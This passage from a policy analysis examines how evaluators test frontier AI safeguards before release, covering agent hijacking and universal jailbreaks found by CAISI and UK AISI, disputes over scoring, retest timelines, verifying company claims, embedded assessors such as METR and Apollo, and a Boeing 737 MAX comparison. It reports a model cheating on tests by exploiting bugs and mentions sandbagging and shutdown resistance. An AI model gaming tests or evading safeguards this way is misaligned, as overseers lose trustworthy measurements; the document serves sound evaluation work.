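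The team kept working on the flaws and combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that take control of an AI agent. The full attack then worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

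That is the only repair time in either company's post. The case was urgent because people were already using the product. OpenAI did not say whether CAISI tested the fix.

UK AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's engineering, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. It also turned a set of the institute's universal jailbreaks into a test for measuring later improvements to its monitoring system. OpenAI wrote that it had "triaged" the reports, meaning it had assessed and prioritised them, so it may not have fixed every vulnerability.

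Anthropic's examples differ in how much the company changed in response. In one, testers got past early classifiers by adding misleading statements to a request, and Anthropic patched the weakness. In another, testers used a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges to evade the usual detection methods. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to address the whole class of attack rather than block only that disguise. The government teams also built a system that automatically improves attacks, and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic was still working on its response when it published the post.

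### Retesting and the closing discussion

OpenAI reported that UK AISI believed OpenAI's full moderation system had become substantially stronger by the end of the 2025 work. Testers could still find universal attacks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while developing them. Outside a test, those warnings would probably have led to a ban. This is encouraging, though OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the repairs. Anthropic reported no retest results, although it kept giving the testers newer versions.

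A year later, the results for GPT-5.6 were less reassuring. OpenAI reported in the system card that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some of them worked throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

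The subject may explain part of the difference, since the 2025 work concerned biology. Harmful cyber work often looks just like the defensive work that OpenAI wants to allow, so it is hard to block one without the other. Expert testers were still breaking the cyber safeguards after several rounds of repair.

The two 2025 posts do not mention a closing discussion either. A useful one would establish, for each finding, whether the company has repaired it, whether the evaluators have retested the repair, and where the two sides still disagree. "Repaired" and "repaired and retested" should be separate entries, because evaluators have checked only the second.

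### Four replies and the evidence each needs

A developer can reply to a finding by arguing that the test is broken, that it intended the behaviour, or that the risk is real but minor, or by saying that it has fixed the problem. Altman's description of the GPT-5.6 review mentioned only fixes and arguments that the behaviour was intended.

Evaluators should accept that a test is broken if the company identifies a specific fault and the evaluators can reproduce it. This is easy when a tool returns an error and harder when the dispute is about scoring. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI traced one poor safety score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and concluded that these requests did not violate its policies. That may well be right, since people sometimes need to translate a threat they have received. But the model had done what the test recorded, so OpenAI was disputing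 the test's standard. In such cases, evaluators should ask for a written policy that predates the result. If they accept the policy, they should apply it to every answer in the test.

A policy written before the test is the best evidence that the company intended a behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is safe. Evaluators can agree that a company meant its model to help with vulnerability research and still report that the help is dangerous.

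Companies sometimes give a milder version of this reply, which explains a finding without disputing it. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol "cheated" on software tasks at an unusually high rate, by exploiting bugs in the tests or using prohibited methods. METR therefore did not consider its estimate of the model's abilities robust. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might reflect better instruction-following and training that made the model more persistent. Its own experiments gave this some support, because they had linked an increase in certain misaligned behaviours to persistence. A stronger test would compare versions of the model trained with and without the extra persistence. Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, the model still broke the rules, and evaluators should not lower the reported rate of cheating because of it.

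To show that a risk is minor, a company needs to measure it. Anthropic tried to do this in June 2026 by showing that weaker models could produce the same results as Fable 5. A company should also report how often the attack works, and someone should seriously try to make the attack worse. The ChatGPT Agent flaws are a warning, because if CAISI had reported them on the first day, both sides could have agreed in good faith that they were harmless.

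Another common argument is that real attackers would lack the testers' privileges. OpenAI pointed out in 2025 that UK AISI could see internal information and did not risk being banned, so it found failures that would be much harder for malicious users to discover. Evaluators can check this by repeating the attack with normal access and counting how many attempts they make before the company bans the account. But they should start from what they already know, because an attacker may learn a working method from someone else.

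If a company replies that it has fixed a problem, evaluators should retest the version it will release. They did not manage this with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. The safeguards may have been sound, but UK AISI could not verify this.

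Repeating the original attack shows only whether the repair stops that attack. While preparing GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested its best automatically discovered jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly weakened the model. With the early safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks, and after further repairs it succeeded on none. This is good evidence that OpenAI stopped that attack, but UK AISI kept finding others. If evaluators have no time to try new attacks, they have to rely on the company's formal statement, or attestation, that the repair works.

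### How correct answers can produce a wrong score

Suppose evaluators send a model 200 harmful requests and the safeguards fail 20 times, a failure rate of 10%. The company's experts read those 20 answers and object to some, including one that contains only textbook chemistry and one that describes a method that could not work. They persuade the evaluators to drop eight, which leaves 12 failures, or 6%.

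The evaluators then apply the same standard to the 180 answers they had scored as safe and find six that gave real help to an attacker. Perhaps the model refused at first and then answered anyway, and the scoring software checked only the opening. The corrected total is 18 failures.

| Stage | Failures in 200 requests | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original scoring | 20 | 10% |
| After experts review only the 20 failures | 12 | 6% |
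| After evaluators also review the 180 passes | 18 | 9% |

The company's experts may have been right about all eight answers, but the 6% was still further from the true rate than the original 10%. The scoring had made mistakes in both directions that partly cancelled out, and the experts removed only the ones that hurt their employer. If officials had accepted rates up to 8%, the model would have passed after the partial review and failed after the full one.

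The missed failures are easy to overlook. The scoring was wrong about eight of the 20 failures (40%) but only six of the 180 passes (about 3%), so an evaluator who glanced at a few passes would probably find no errors. Because there were nine times as many passes as failures, even that small error rate changed the result.

In a test of dangerous capabilities, company staff have reason to question the model's successes. They may be right to do so. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that exploits a bug in the test hasn't shown that it can break into a real network. But evaluators who discount those successes should also look for failures caused by broken tools.

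### Ways to prevent one-sided correction

The easiest protection is to write the scoring rule before anyone sees the results. Evaluators can show it to company experts, who may notice that it would count harmless textbook material as a failure. Both sides then argue about the rule without knowing whom it will help. This takes a day or two at the start. No rule will cover every strange answer, so evaluators should be able to change it later if they rescore all 200 answers.

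Reviewing the passes takes longer than reviewing the failures. If a specialist needs ten minutes for each answer, 20 failures take a little over three hours and 180 passes take 30 hours. Records of an AI agent working for hours would take much longer to review. A sample takes less time but can easily miss the problem. In the example, a random sample of 30 passes would contain one of the six missed failures on average, and would contain none about a third of the time. Evaluators can improve their chances by using software to pick out suspicious passes, such as unusually long refusals, and reading those as well as a random sample.

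Undisclosed tests protect against a company preparing for the questions, whether deliberately or because its engineers naturally fix what they have seen. NIST uses such tests in its AI Technology Evaluation programme, which Kelley (2026) reported in July in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The programme grades models' performance in selected areas with exclusive data, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes as "sequestered", meaning that NIST keeps it separate.

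The main drawback of keeping tests secret is that company engineers can't point out faults in tests they haven't seen. Tests also don't stay secret, because evaluators often have to show the company a request to explain a finding. Evaluators then need new ones, and a good biology or cyber task takes a specialist considerable time to write.

Evaluators who have spent weeks with helpful, persuasive engineers may start to see borderline answers as the engineers do. A colleague who missed the briefings can rescore the answers using only the written rule, without knowing which ones the company disputed. The colleague may repeat a mistake that an engineer had already corrected, so the evaluators should first update the rule with any technical facts they have confirmed. Rescoring also requires a second specialist, which is hard for a centre as small as CAISI to provide.

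The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres assess models independently of both the developers and the agencies that make the final decision. Its main concern is that the NSA's director both sets and applies the standard for covered models, but the centres' staff could also do the rescoring. The proposal acknowledges that another assessor would add time and expense, but argues that the cost is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

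A retest needs new cases as well as the old ones. Evaluators could repeat the 18 failed requests, then write others that exploit the same weakness in different words, in another language or over several messages. If the safeguards block all 18 originals but miss many of the new requests, the company's fix is too narrow. Evaluators should also include harmless requests, since a company can stop almost any attack by blocking too much. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 also blocked too much, though to a lesser degree.

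### What a 30-day limit leaves time for

An earlier draft of President Trump's June order allowed 90 days for a review instead of 30, according to Just Security. Ninety days would have been about right for the repeated rounds of testing and repair that OpenAI and UK AISI carried out in 2025. The four private organisations that tested GPT-5.6's safeguards had more than a month from 3 June 2026, and OpenAI reported dealing with all their findings before launch.

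Here is an invented schedule for a 30-day review.

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Opening briefing, set-up, agreement on the scoring rule |
| 4–12 | First round of tests, with daily answers to practical questions |
| 13–15 | Findings, company replies, review of passes |
| 16–21 | Repairs |
| 22–27 | Retest with new cases, rescoring by someone who missed the briefings |
| 28–30 | Closing discussion |

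This leaves time for one full round, with almost no room for delays. If the evaluators find a serious weakness on day 20, the company might fix it before launch, but the evaluators would struggle to retest the fix properly. A redesign like Anthropic's after the universal jailbreak probably wouldn't fit in six days.

Most of the time goes into making a repair that covers more than the reported attack, and then checking it. Finding problems is faster. UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours and often needed only hours to break GPT-5.6's. It therefore makes sense to attack the safeguards in the first few days and leave some of the capability tests until the engineers are busy with repairs. Capability results can wait a little because they usually affect the release decision more than the design of a fix.

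Shorter periods are possible too. Before President Trump signed the order, a writer in Lawfare suggested that companies might agree to testing two or three weeks before general release. That could be enough for the proposal's purpose, which was to measure a model's cyber abilities and warn the people who defend important networks, but it would leave little time for repairs.

Evaluators can gain time by starting earlier or continuing after the release. In 2025 both companies gave government testers prototypes of their safeguards, so the testers did not have to wait for a finished product. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work with evaluators can be more valuable than a single evaluation before release. Testing that begins only after launch is a poor substitute for testing beforehand. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that when Anthropic kept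 Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September 2026, the institute missed the period when the company could still change the safeguards before launch.

Congress may extend the time limit. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. It would require reviews of covered models and allow 30 days for each, with a possible 30-day extension. Companies would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release a model anyway if the government missed its deadline.

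A deadline like that protects companies from endless reviews, but it could also reward slow answers. If a company took five days to explain an odd result, the evaluators would lose a sixth of a 30-day review, at no loss to the company. One remedy is to pause the deadline while evaluators wait for information they need. The White House's existing framework may already do this, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unpublished in mid-October. Companies would want protection in return, because evaluators could extend a review indefinitely by asking more questions. The two sides could agree to pause the deadline only for written requests that the evaluators mark as essential, and only after the company has had two working days to answer.

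## Checking what company staff say

Company staff can answer every written request on time and still be wrong. Copying their answer into a report adds nothing to it, so an evaluator needs to find out what else supports the claim. Governments have published almost nothing about how their evaluators do this. The best documented practice comes from METR and other private assessors, which work under agreements with the developers.

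### Five kinds of support for a claim

The table ranks the support a claim can have from strongest to weakest.

| Support | What the evaluator has | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | The evaluator's own test, with the same result | The test conditions may differ from those in the claim |
| Shown in original records | Logs, code or messages from the time of the event | The company may have chosen which records to show |
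| Confirmed separately | Matching accounts from several employees, questioned apart | They may all have relied on the same wrong source |
| Formally attested | A signed statement from the company | The signer may be mistaken, or the wording may leave a gap |
| Merely stated | One person's word in a meeting | The speaker may be guessing, confused or dishonest |

Financial auditors reason similarly. Under American auditing standards, evidence that auditors obtain themselves is generally more reliable than evidence they get indirectly, and a signed statement from managers can't replace the auditors' other checks.

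The order is only a guide. An attestation from a manager who had the logs searched may be stronger evidence than two engineers' memories. Some claims about a training run that took months can't reach the top grade because evaluators can't repeat the run, so original records are usually the best available support. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies whether models resist being shut down. Steidley argued that outsiders need the training data to establish whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of shutdown resistance.

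### Following one claim through all five

At the first briefing, a release engineer might tell the evaluators that they are testing the model customers will get. The engineer may mean only that the weights are the same, and may not know that a colleague plans another week of training. Even careful testers can be vague about versions. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato clarified in an online comment that the model was gpt-5-thinking, and agreed it would be good to specify this.

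A company officer could make the claim more exact by signing a formal attestation that identifies the checkpoint, lists every planned difference in the released product and promises to report any change. To sign it honestly, the officer has to ask the people who train and run the model, and one of them may mention the extra week of training. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as "the final launch candidate models". That is firmer than a remark in a meeting, but an attestation needs more careful wording because a company can still change a candidate before launch.

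Evaluators can then separately question the release engineer, someone who runs the servers, and the researcher who did the last internal tests. It is better to ask each of them which checkpoint will ship and when its training stopped than to ask whether a colleague's answer was right, because people tend to agree with colleagues. If two give the same date and the third gives a later one, the evaluators know to look up when training stopped.

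The relevant records include the training log, the release plan and a cryptographic hash of the model's files. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one weight produces a completely different string. If the tested files and the released files have the same hash, the weights are the same. The evaluators should watch the company compute both hashes, since they would have to take a hash sent by email on trust. A match doesn't show whether the classifiers, the standing instructions or the server settings are the same. If the company compresses the model to run it more cheaply, the hash will change even though the model may behave almost identically.

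To check that the released model is the one they tested, evaluators can open an ordinary customer account after launch and repeat some harmless tests. If the model solved 60 of 100 tasks before the release and 57 afterwards, they have no reason for suspicion, because two runs of the same model can easily differ by that much. A fall to 40 would need an explanation. Similar scores show that customers have a model that behaves like the tested one on those tasks, but they don't prove that the weights are identical. If the versions do differ, the public already has the wrong one by the time evaluators find out. Before launch, evaluators have to rely on the records and the attestation.

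Private assessors have not always had the records needed to check what company staff say. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to what it described as the final checkpoint through an API, a connection for sending requests to a model on the company's servers. METR could measure the model's answers, but an API does not show which files produced them, so METR had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the checkpoint was final.

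### What OpenAI assured METR about GPT-5

In the summer of 2025, METR, which has no government authority, evaluated whether GPT-5 might cause a catastrophic loss of control. It needed to know that it had the right version and that the model had performed as well as it could, because otherwise a low score would not be reassuring.

METR had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also uncovered many cases of cheating. But a tester can't tell from the reasoning alone whether training taught the model to leave some thoughts out. To find out, the tester needs to know how the developer trained the model.

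METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to answer. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. The public can't see exactly what OpenAI vouched for, because METR redacted the checklist's specific wording from its report. Sato said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

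OpenAI's answers count as attested at best. They were still useful because METR combined them with its own tests of what the model did and wrote, and OpenAI could vouch for facts that METR could not observe. But if one of those answers had been false, METR might have misinterpreted results that it had measured correctly.

METR has continued to use written questions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied updated answers about key claims from an earlier METR questionnaire. Reusing questions lets an assessor compare a company's answers across models and ask about any that changed. METR also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the company's February 2026 risk report. METR tried to mark each place in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* where nonpublic evidence had informed its conclusions. Government evaluators could do the same in their internal reports, so that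 officials can see whether a conclusion rests on a test or on an engineer's statement.

Two written accounts of an event can look more independent than they are. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in (2026) says that OpenAI's own report drew partly on METR's investigation. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its investigation did not cover whether that report's claims were correct. When the two reports agree, OpenAI may be repeating something it learned from METR, and readers have only the company's account for anything OpenAI's report adds.

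### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

The six METR employees are embedded assessors, meaning outsiders who work inside a developer for a period under an access agreement. They have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), quoting the company's post, reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

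With this access, an assessor can move a claim up the ranking in an afternoon. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system covers all internal use of a model. The assessor can check the logs for gaps and ask the system's maintainer about any they find. A government evaluator who hears the same claim in a three-hour briefing might wait days for a log extract chosen by the company.

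The assessors cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of its architecture because the assessors may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they really matter. Without those details, METR has to take claims about the architecture on trust or test them indirectly.

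Anthropic also keeps the team's work separate from the rest of METR, including researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means the six team members have few colleagues who can check their reasoning against the evidence.

Access to staff is less useful if they can't speak privately. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with employees, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. But some talks between developers and assessors that autumn included discussion of having company employees observe embedded teams as they worked, according to one unnamed person in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. An observer might prevent an assessor from taking a secret to a competitor, but could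 also discourage engineers from speaking freely.

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026), Anthropic wrote that embedded assessors could go beyond testing models by speaking directly to employees, following decisions about how it builds and deploys models, and verifying that it keeps its safety commitments. It added that no standards yet existed for what information assessors should receive.

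### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. None of the four organisations it chose is a government body. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI wrote that assessors would get resources suited to each evaluation, including source code, training data and "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work".

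The terms vary considerably. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of them at length.

| Assessor | Subject | What the description includes about staff |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Researchers who can provide context |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success | Nothing specific; it covers checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
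| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Researchers who can provide context |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings |

Apollo is sending six people for four months, while Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it is technically infeasible, but it agreed not to withhold data merely because the data might be unfavourable.

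### Apollo's rule on what employees say

Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if it establishes the fact independently or obtains a formal attestation from the company. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

For example, an employee might tell Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two days in August. Apollo could check the monitoring records and, if they showed the gap, report it as an established fact. If it couldn't get the records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might confirm the gap, or reply that the system was off for only one group of users. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn that the company would not formally answer one of Apollo's questions.

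The rule prevents a spoken mistake from becoming a published finding, and it makes OpenAI take responsibility for what its staff say. If Apollo couldn't disclose a refusal, OpenAI could hide an awkward fact by declining to sign. But a request for attestation also reveals to the company what someone has said. If only a few people knew about the monitoring gap, managers could easily guess who had mentioned it. Apollo can reduce this risk by requesting an attestation only when a search of the records fails.

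If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, OpenAI must be brought in before they have a substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report. This procedure may stop someone from revealing a trade secret by accident, but it also makes the assessors a poor outlet for an employee who wants to report something that managers would rather keep quiet.

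A government could sensibly apply Apollo's rule to published conclusions, but not to decisions about what to test. An evaluator who hears about a monitoring gap should be able to investigate it the same day, even without a signature from the company.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

In September, Altman had promised assessors "employee-like access". Several critics argued the November terms fell far short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

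Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves each member of the research teams and chooses the staff they may speak to. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as a start but pointed out that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic had presented such checks as one of the main purposes of embedding assessors.

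Some of the sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and that nobody could explain why they had to after what Altman had promised.

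The dismissals may also affect what other employees tell assessors. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied that they had followed the working norms of the time, and warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Their account of OpenAI's motives needs some caution because they are in a dispute with the company. But an engineer could decide that it is safer to say little to outsiders without knowing who was right.

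OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the company was giving access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims.

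Ahmad's reply is partly right about questions the assessors already know to ask. With training data, checkpoints and monitoring records, Apollo can check a claim about training better than it could by interviewing engineers. But the critics are right about problems that nobody has thought to ask about. An assessor may stumble on such a problem by reading everyday messages or talking to whoever is available, but is much less likely to find it with a fixed list of topics and people. In the Boeing 737 MAX case, prosecutors found some of their most important evidence in messages between two employees.

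### What Boeing told the aviation regulator

The Aircraft Evaluation Group of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much training pilots need before they fly a new type of airliner. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to need only a computer-based course for the 737 MAX. Simulator training would have cost airlines more and made the plane harder to sell.

The Justice Department described what happened in a statement of facts attached to its 2021 agreement with Boeing, and in its indictment of a Boeing pilot later that year. Boeing accepted the statement of facts as accurate. The case concerned the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could automatically push the plane's nose down.

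In a June 2015 briefing, Boeing staff told the group that MCAS could activate only in a particular sharp turn at high speed. Boeing later expanded MCAS to operate at low speeds too, including around take-off and landing. The group did not know this in August 2016, when it provisionally decided that a computer-based course would be enough.

Mark Forkner, the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot, discovered the change that November while flying a simulator. He wrote to a fellow technical pilot that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it wasn't a lie, because no one had told them. According to the Justice Department, neither then told the group about the change. In January 2017 Forkner asked the group to delete a reference to MCAS from its draft report, saying the system operated far outside normal flight.

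The group's July 2017 report required only the computer-based course and did not mention MCAS. US airlines' manuals and training materials also left out MCAS, so pilots could fly the plane without knowing it existed.

A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. MCAS had activated on both flights, and 346 people died. The group learned about the expansion only after the first crash.

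Other Boeing employees had told the FAA officials judging the plane's airworthiness about the expanded system. But the information did not reach the Aircraft Evaluation Group, a separate part of the FAA that needed it to decide how to train the plane's pilots. American AI reviews could fail in the same way, because a developer may brief CAISI, the NSA and the White House separately. Evaluators can guard against this by asking a company what it has told other agencies about the same system and comparing the answers.

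### The prosecutions

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to defer the prosecution. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, made up of a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of those who died. The department blamed the deception on the two technical pilots and concluded that senior management had not facilitated it.

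But in March 2022 a Texas jury took less than two hours to acquit Forkner of four counts of wire fraud. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers kept the change from him and that he was a scapegoat.

Boeing's admissions still stand after the verdict, because the jury decided a different question. Prosecutors had accused Forkner of a scheme to defraud airlines and had to prove his intent beyond reasonable doubt. Boeing had accepted the department's account to avoid a trial. But the acquittal is a good reason not to treat the case as simply one of a dishonest pilot.

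The case against the company continued for more than three years after that. In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but the judge rejected the deal in December, partly because of how the two sides would choose an independent monitor. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested more than $1.1 billion, including further compensation for the families. The judge dismissed the case that November, although some families objected. He wrote that he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest, but that he had no authority to refuse it.

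### Lying, not knowing and not being asked

Company staff can give evaluators a false impression because they are lying, because they do not know the truth, or because they know it but are never asked the right question. Each problem needs different checks.

| Problem | Checks that can catch it | Checks that often miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker lies | Reproducing the result, reading original records, asking several people separately about details | An attestation based only on the speaker's word |
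| The speaker does not know | Asking how the speaker knows, questioning the team that made the change, requiring a search before an attestation | Threatening penalties, or asking a colleague who relied on the same source |
| Nobody asks | Open questions, a duty to report changes, letting staff approach evaluators, reading records beyond those requested | Checking only the answers already given |

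Forkner's own messages indicate that he did not know Boeing had expanded MCAS until November 2016. Legal penalties for false statements could not have made him give a correct answer before then, but the engineers who changed the software could have given one. A test could also have revealed the change, since Forkner discovered it while flying a simulator, and an FAA pilot in the same session might have noticed it too.

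According to the Justice Department, Boeing's technical pilots then concealed what they knew. An attestation from those pilots alone would probably have been little help, because they would have been vouching for themselves. A company-wide attestation might have worked better if Boeing had first asked its flight-control engineers to check it. The pilots' messages would have exposed the problem, but regulators rarely get to read a company's internal chat before they make a decision.

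Evaluators can also ask a company, shortly before they publish, to confirm that nothing has changed since the briefing. Boeing's description of MCAS was two years old when the group published its report. If the group had asked in June 2017 whether the system had changed, an honest employee would have had an obvious chance to correct the description, and anyone who wanted to hide the change would have had to tell a specific lie, which is riskier than staying silent.

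AI developers change their products much faster than aircraft makers do. An engineer may correctly explain on day two of a review that a classifier reads the whole conversation, and a colleague may limit it to the latest message on day 15 to save computing power. Neither has lied, but the evaluators' description of the safeguard is now wrong. They would discover this if they tested the classifier again or if the company had to report changes. Asking the first engineer again might not help, because that engineer may not know about the change.

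Evaluators don't have time to check everything this thoroughly in 30 days. Suppose they write down 40 claims during the opening briefing and decide that six of them would change their conclusions if false. Those six deserve a test or a search of the original records. For the other 34, an attestation or a plain statement may be enough, provided the evaluators note which it was. A few days before the review ends, they can send the company the six claims again and ask what has changed and what else its staff would want to know if they were doing the testing.

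## Recording the briefings and reporting them

Evaluators need an exact record of what a company's staff said in the first week of a review so that they can send the company its claims again in the last week. They also need this record later, when an official asks why a failure rate fell from 10% to 9% and who suggested the correction.

American agencies already have a general duty to keep notes of these briefings, because the Federal Records Act requires them to document their decisions adequately. A federal employee who discusses official business in a private messaging app has 20 days to copy the messages to an official account. But the law doesn't specify what a briefing record must contain, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI appears to have published a template.

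### What the record should hold

A useful record starts with who attended and what each person worked on. It quotes the evaluators' questions word for word, because a correct answer to a narrow question can look false if the question is recorded as a broader one. The note-taker writes beside each answer how the speaker knew it, and later adds what support the evaluators found. Documents need a date and version number, since a company may revise its description of a safeguard twice in a month.

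Evaluators should also list the questions the company refused to answer and the documents it refused to share, with its reasons. One refusal about a classifier may mean nothing, but a list could show that the company declined every question about it.

The easiest detail to leave out of a briefing record is how a test or finding changed after the company answered a question. Only someone who can read all these changes together will notice if every correction from the company lowered the measured risk.

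This invented entry concerns a tool fault that had lowered a model's score.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Meeting | 9 March, video call, unclassified |
| Present | Two evaluators; the developer's tools engineer and a safety researcher |
| Question | "Why do ten of the 50 cyber tasks end with the same error?" |
| Answer | The engineer had seen the file tool reject long file names. The researcher guessed that it had also happened in the company's own tests. |
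| Documents | Four pages of the engineer's error log, dated 6 March |
| Refused | The company's own scores on these tasks, because its lawyer had not cleared them. Decision due 11 March. |
| Support | The evaluators reproduced the error on 10 March |
| Change | The evaluators repaired the tool and reran all ten tasks. The score rose from 15 to 20 out of 50. |
| Correction by the company | None by the deadline |

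An entry like this might take 15 minutes to write, which is too long for every message in a daily channel. Evaluators can save those messages and write a full entry only when an answer changes something. After a classified briefing, they need two versions of the entry, because colleagues without clearance should at least be able to see the date, the subject and whether a result changed.

### How the FDA records its meetings

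The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has held formal meetings with drug companies for decades, and it set out detailed rules for them in guidance issued in August (FDA 2026). The guidance isn't legally binding, but the main deadlines come from commitments the agency made when Congress renewed the fees that companies pay for drug reviews.

A company sends a written meeting request with an agenda, a list of the people it will bring and no more than ten questions. FDA staff discuss the questions among themselves and must send preliminary answers at least five calendar days before most types of meeting, or at least two days before the most urgent type and some routine ones. If the answers satisfy the company and the FDA agrees, they cancel the meeting and the preliminary answers become the official record.

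An FDA employee chairs the meeting, and nobody may make an audio or video recording. The FDA usually asks the company to sum up what the two sides agreed, so that they can catch any misunderstanding before the meeting ends.

The FDA then has 30 calendar days to issue official minutes, which list agreements, disagreements, unresolved issues and next steps rather than transcribing the meeting. FDA staff may add something they didn't mention at the meeting, but they have to distinguish it from what was discussed.

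A company that disagrees with the FDA's minutes of a meeting first contacts the FDA's project manager. If that doesn't resolve the disagreement, the company describes it to the FDA in writing. The FDA then either leaves the minutes unchanged or issues an addendum, which also records any objections the company still has. Separately, the company has 20 days after receiving the minutes to ask clarifying questions, and the FDA has 20 days to answer.

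AI evaluators could copy much of this. The government writes the official record, so the company cannot quietly improve its answers afterward. The company can record any objection in an addendum.

The time limits would have to be shorter. The FDA's fastest meetings, for stalled drug programmes and important safety issues, can take place up to 30 days after the request, by which time even an AI review of the maximum length would be over. The last column below suggests limits that might fit into 30 days.

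| Step | FDA | 30-day AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Final questions and background | From the date of the request to 30 days before the meeting, depending on its type | Two working days before |
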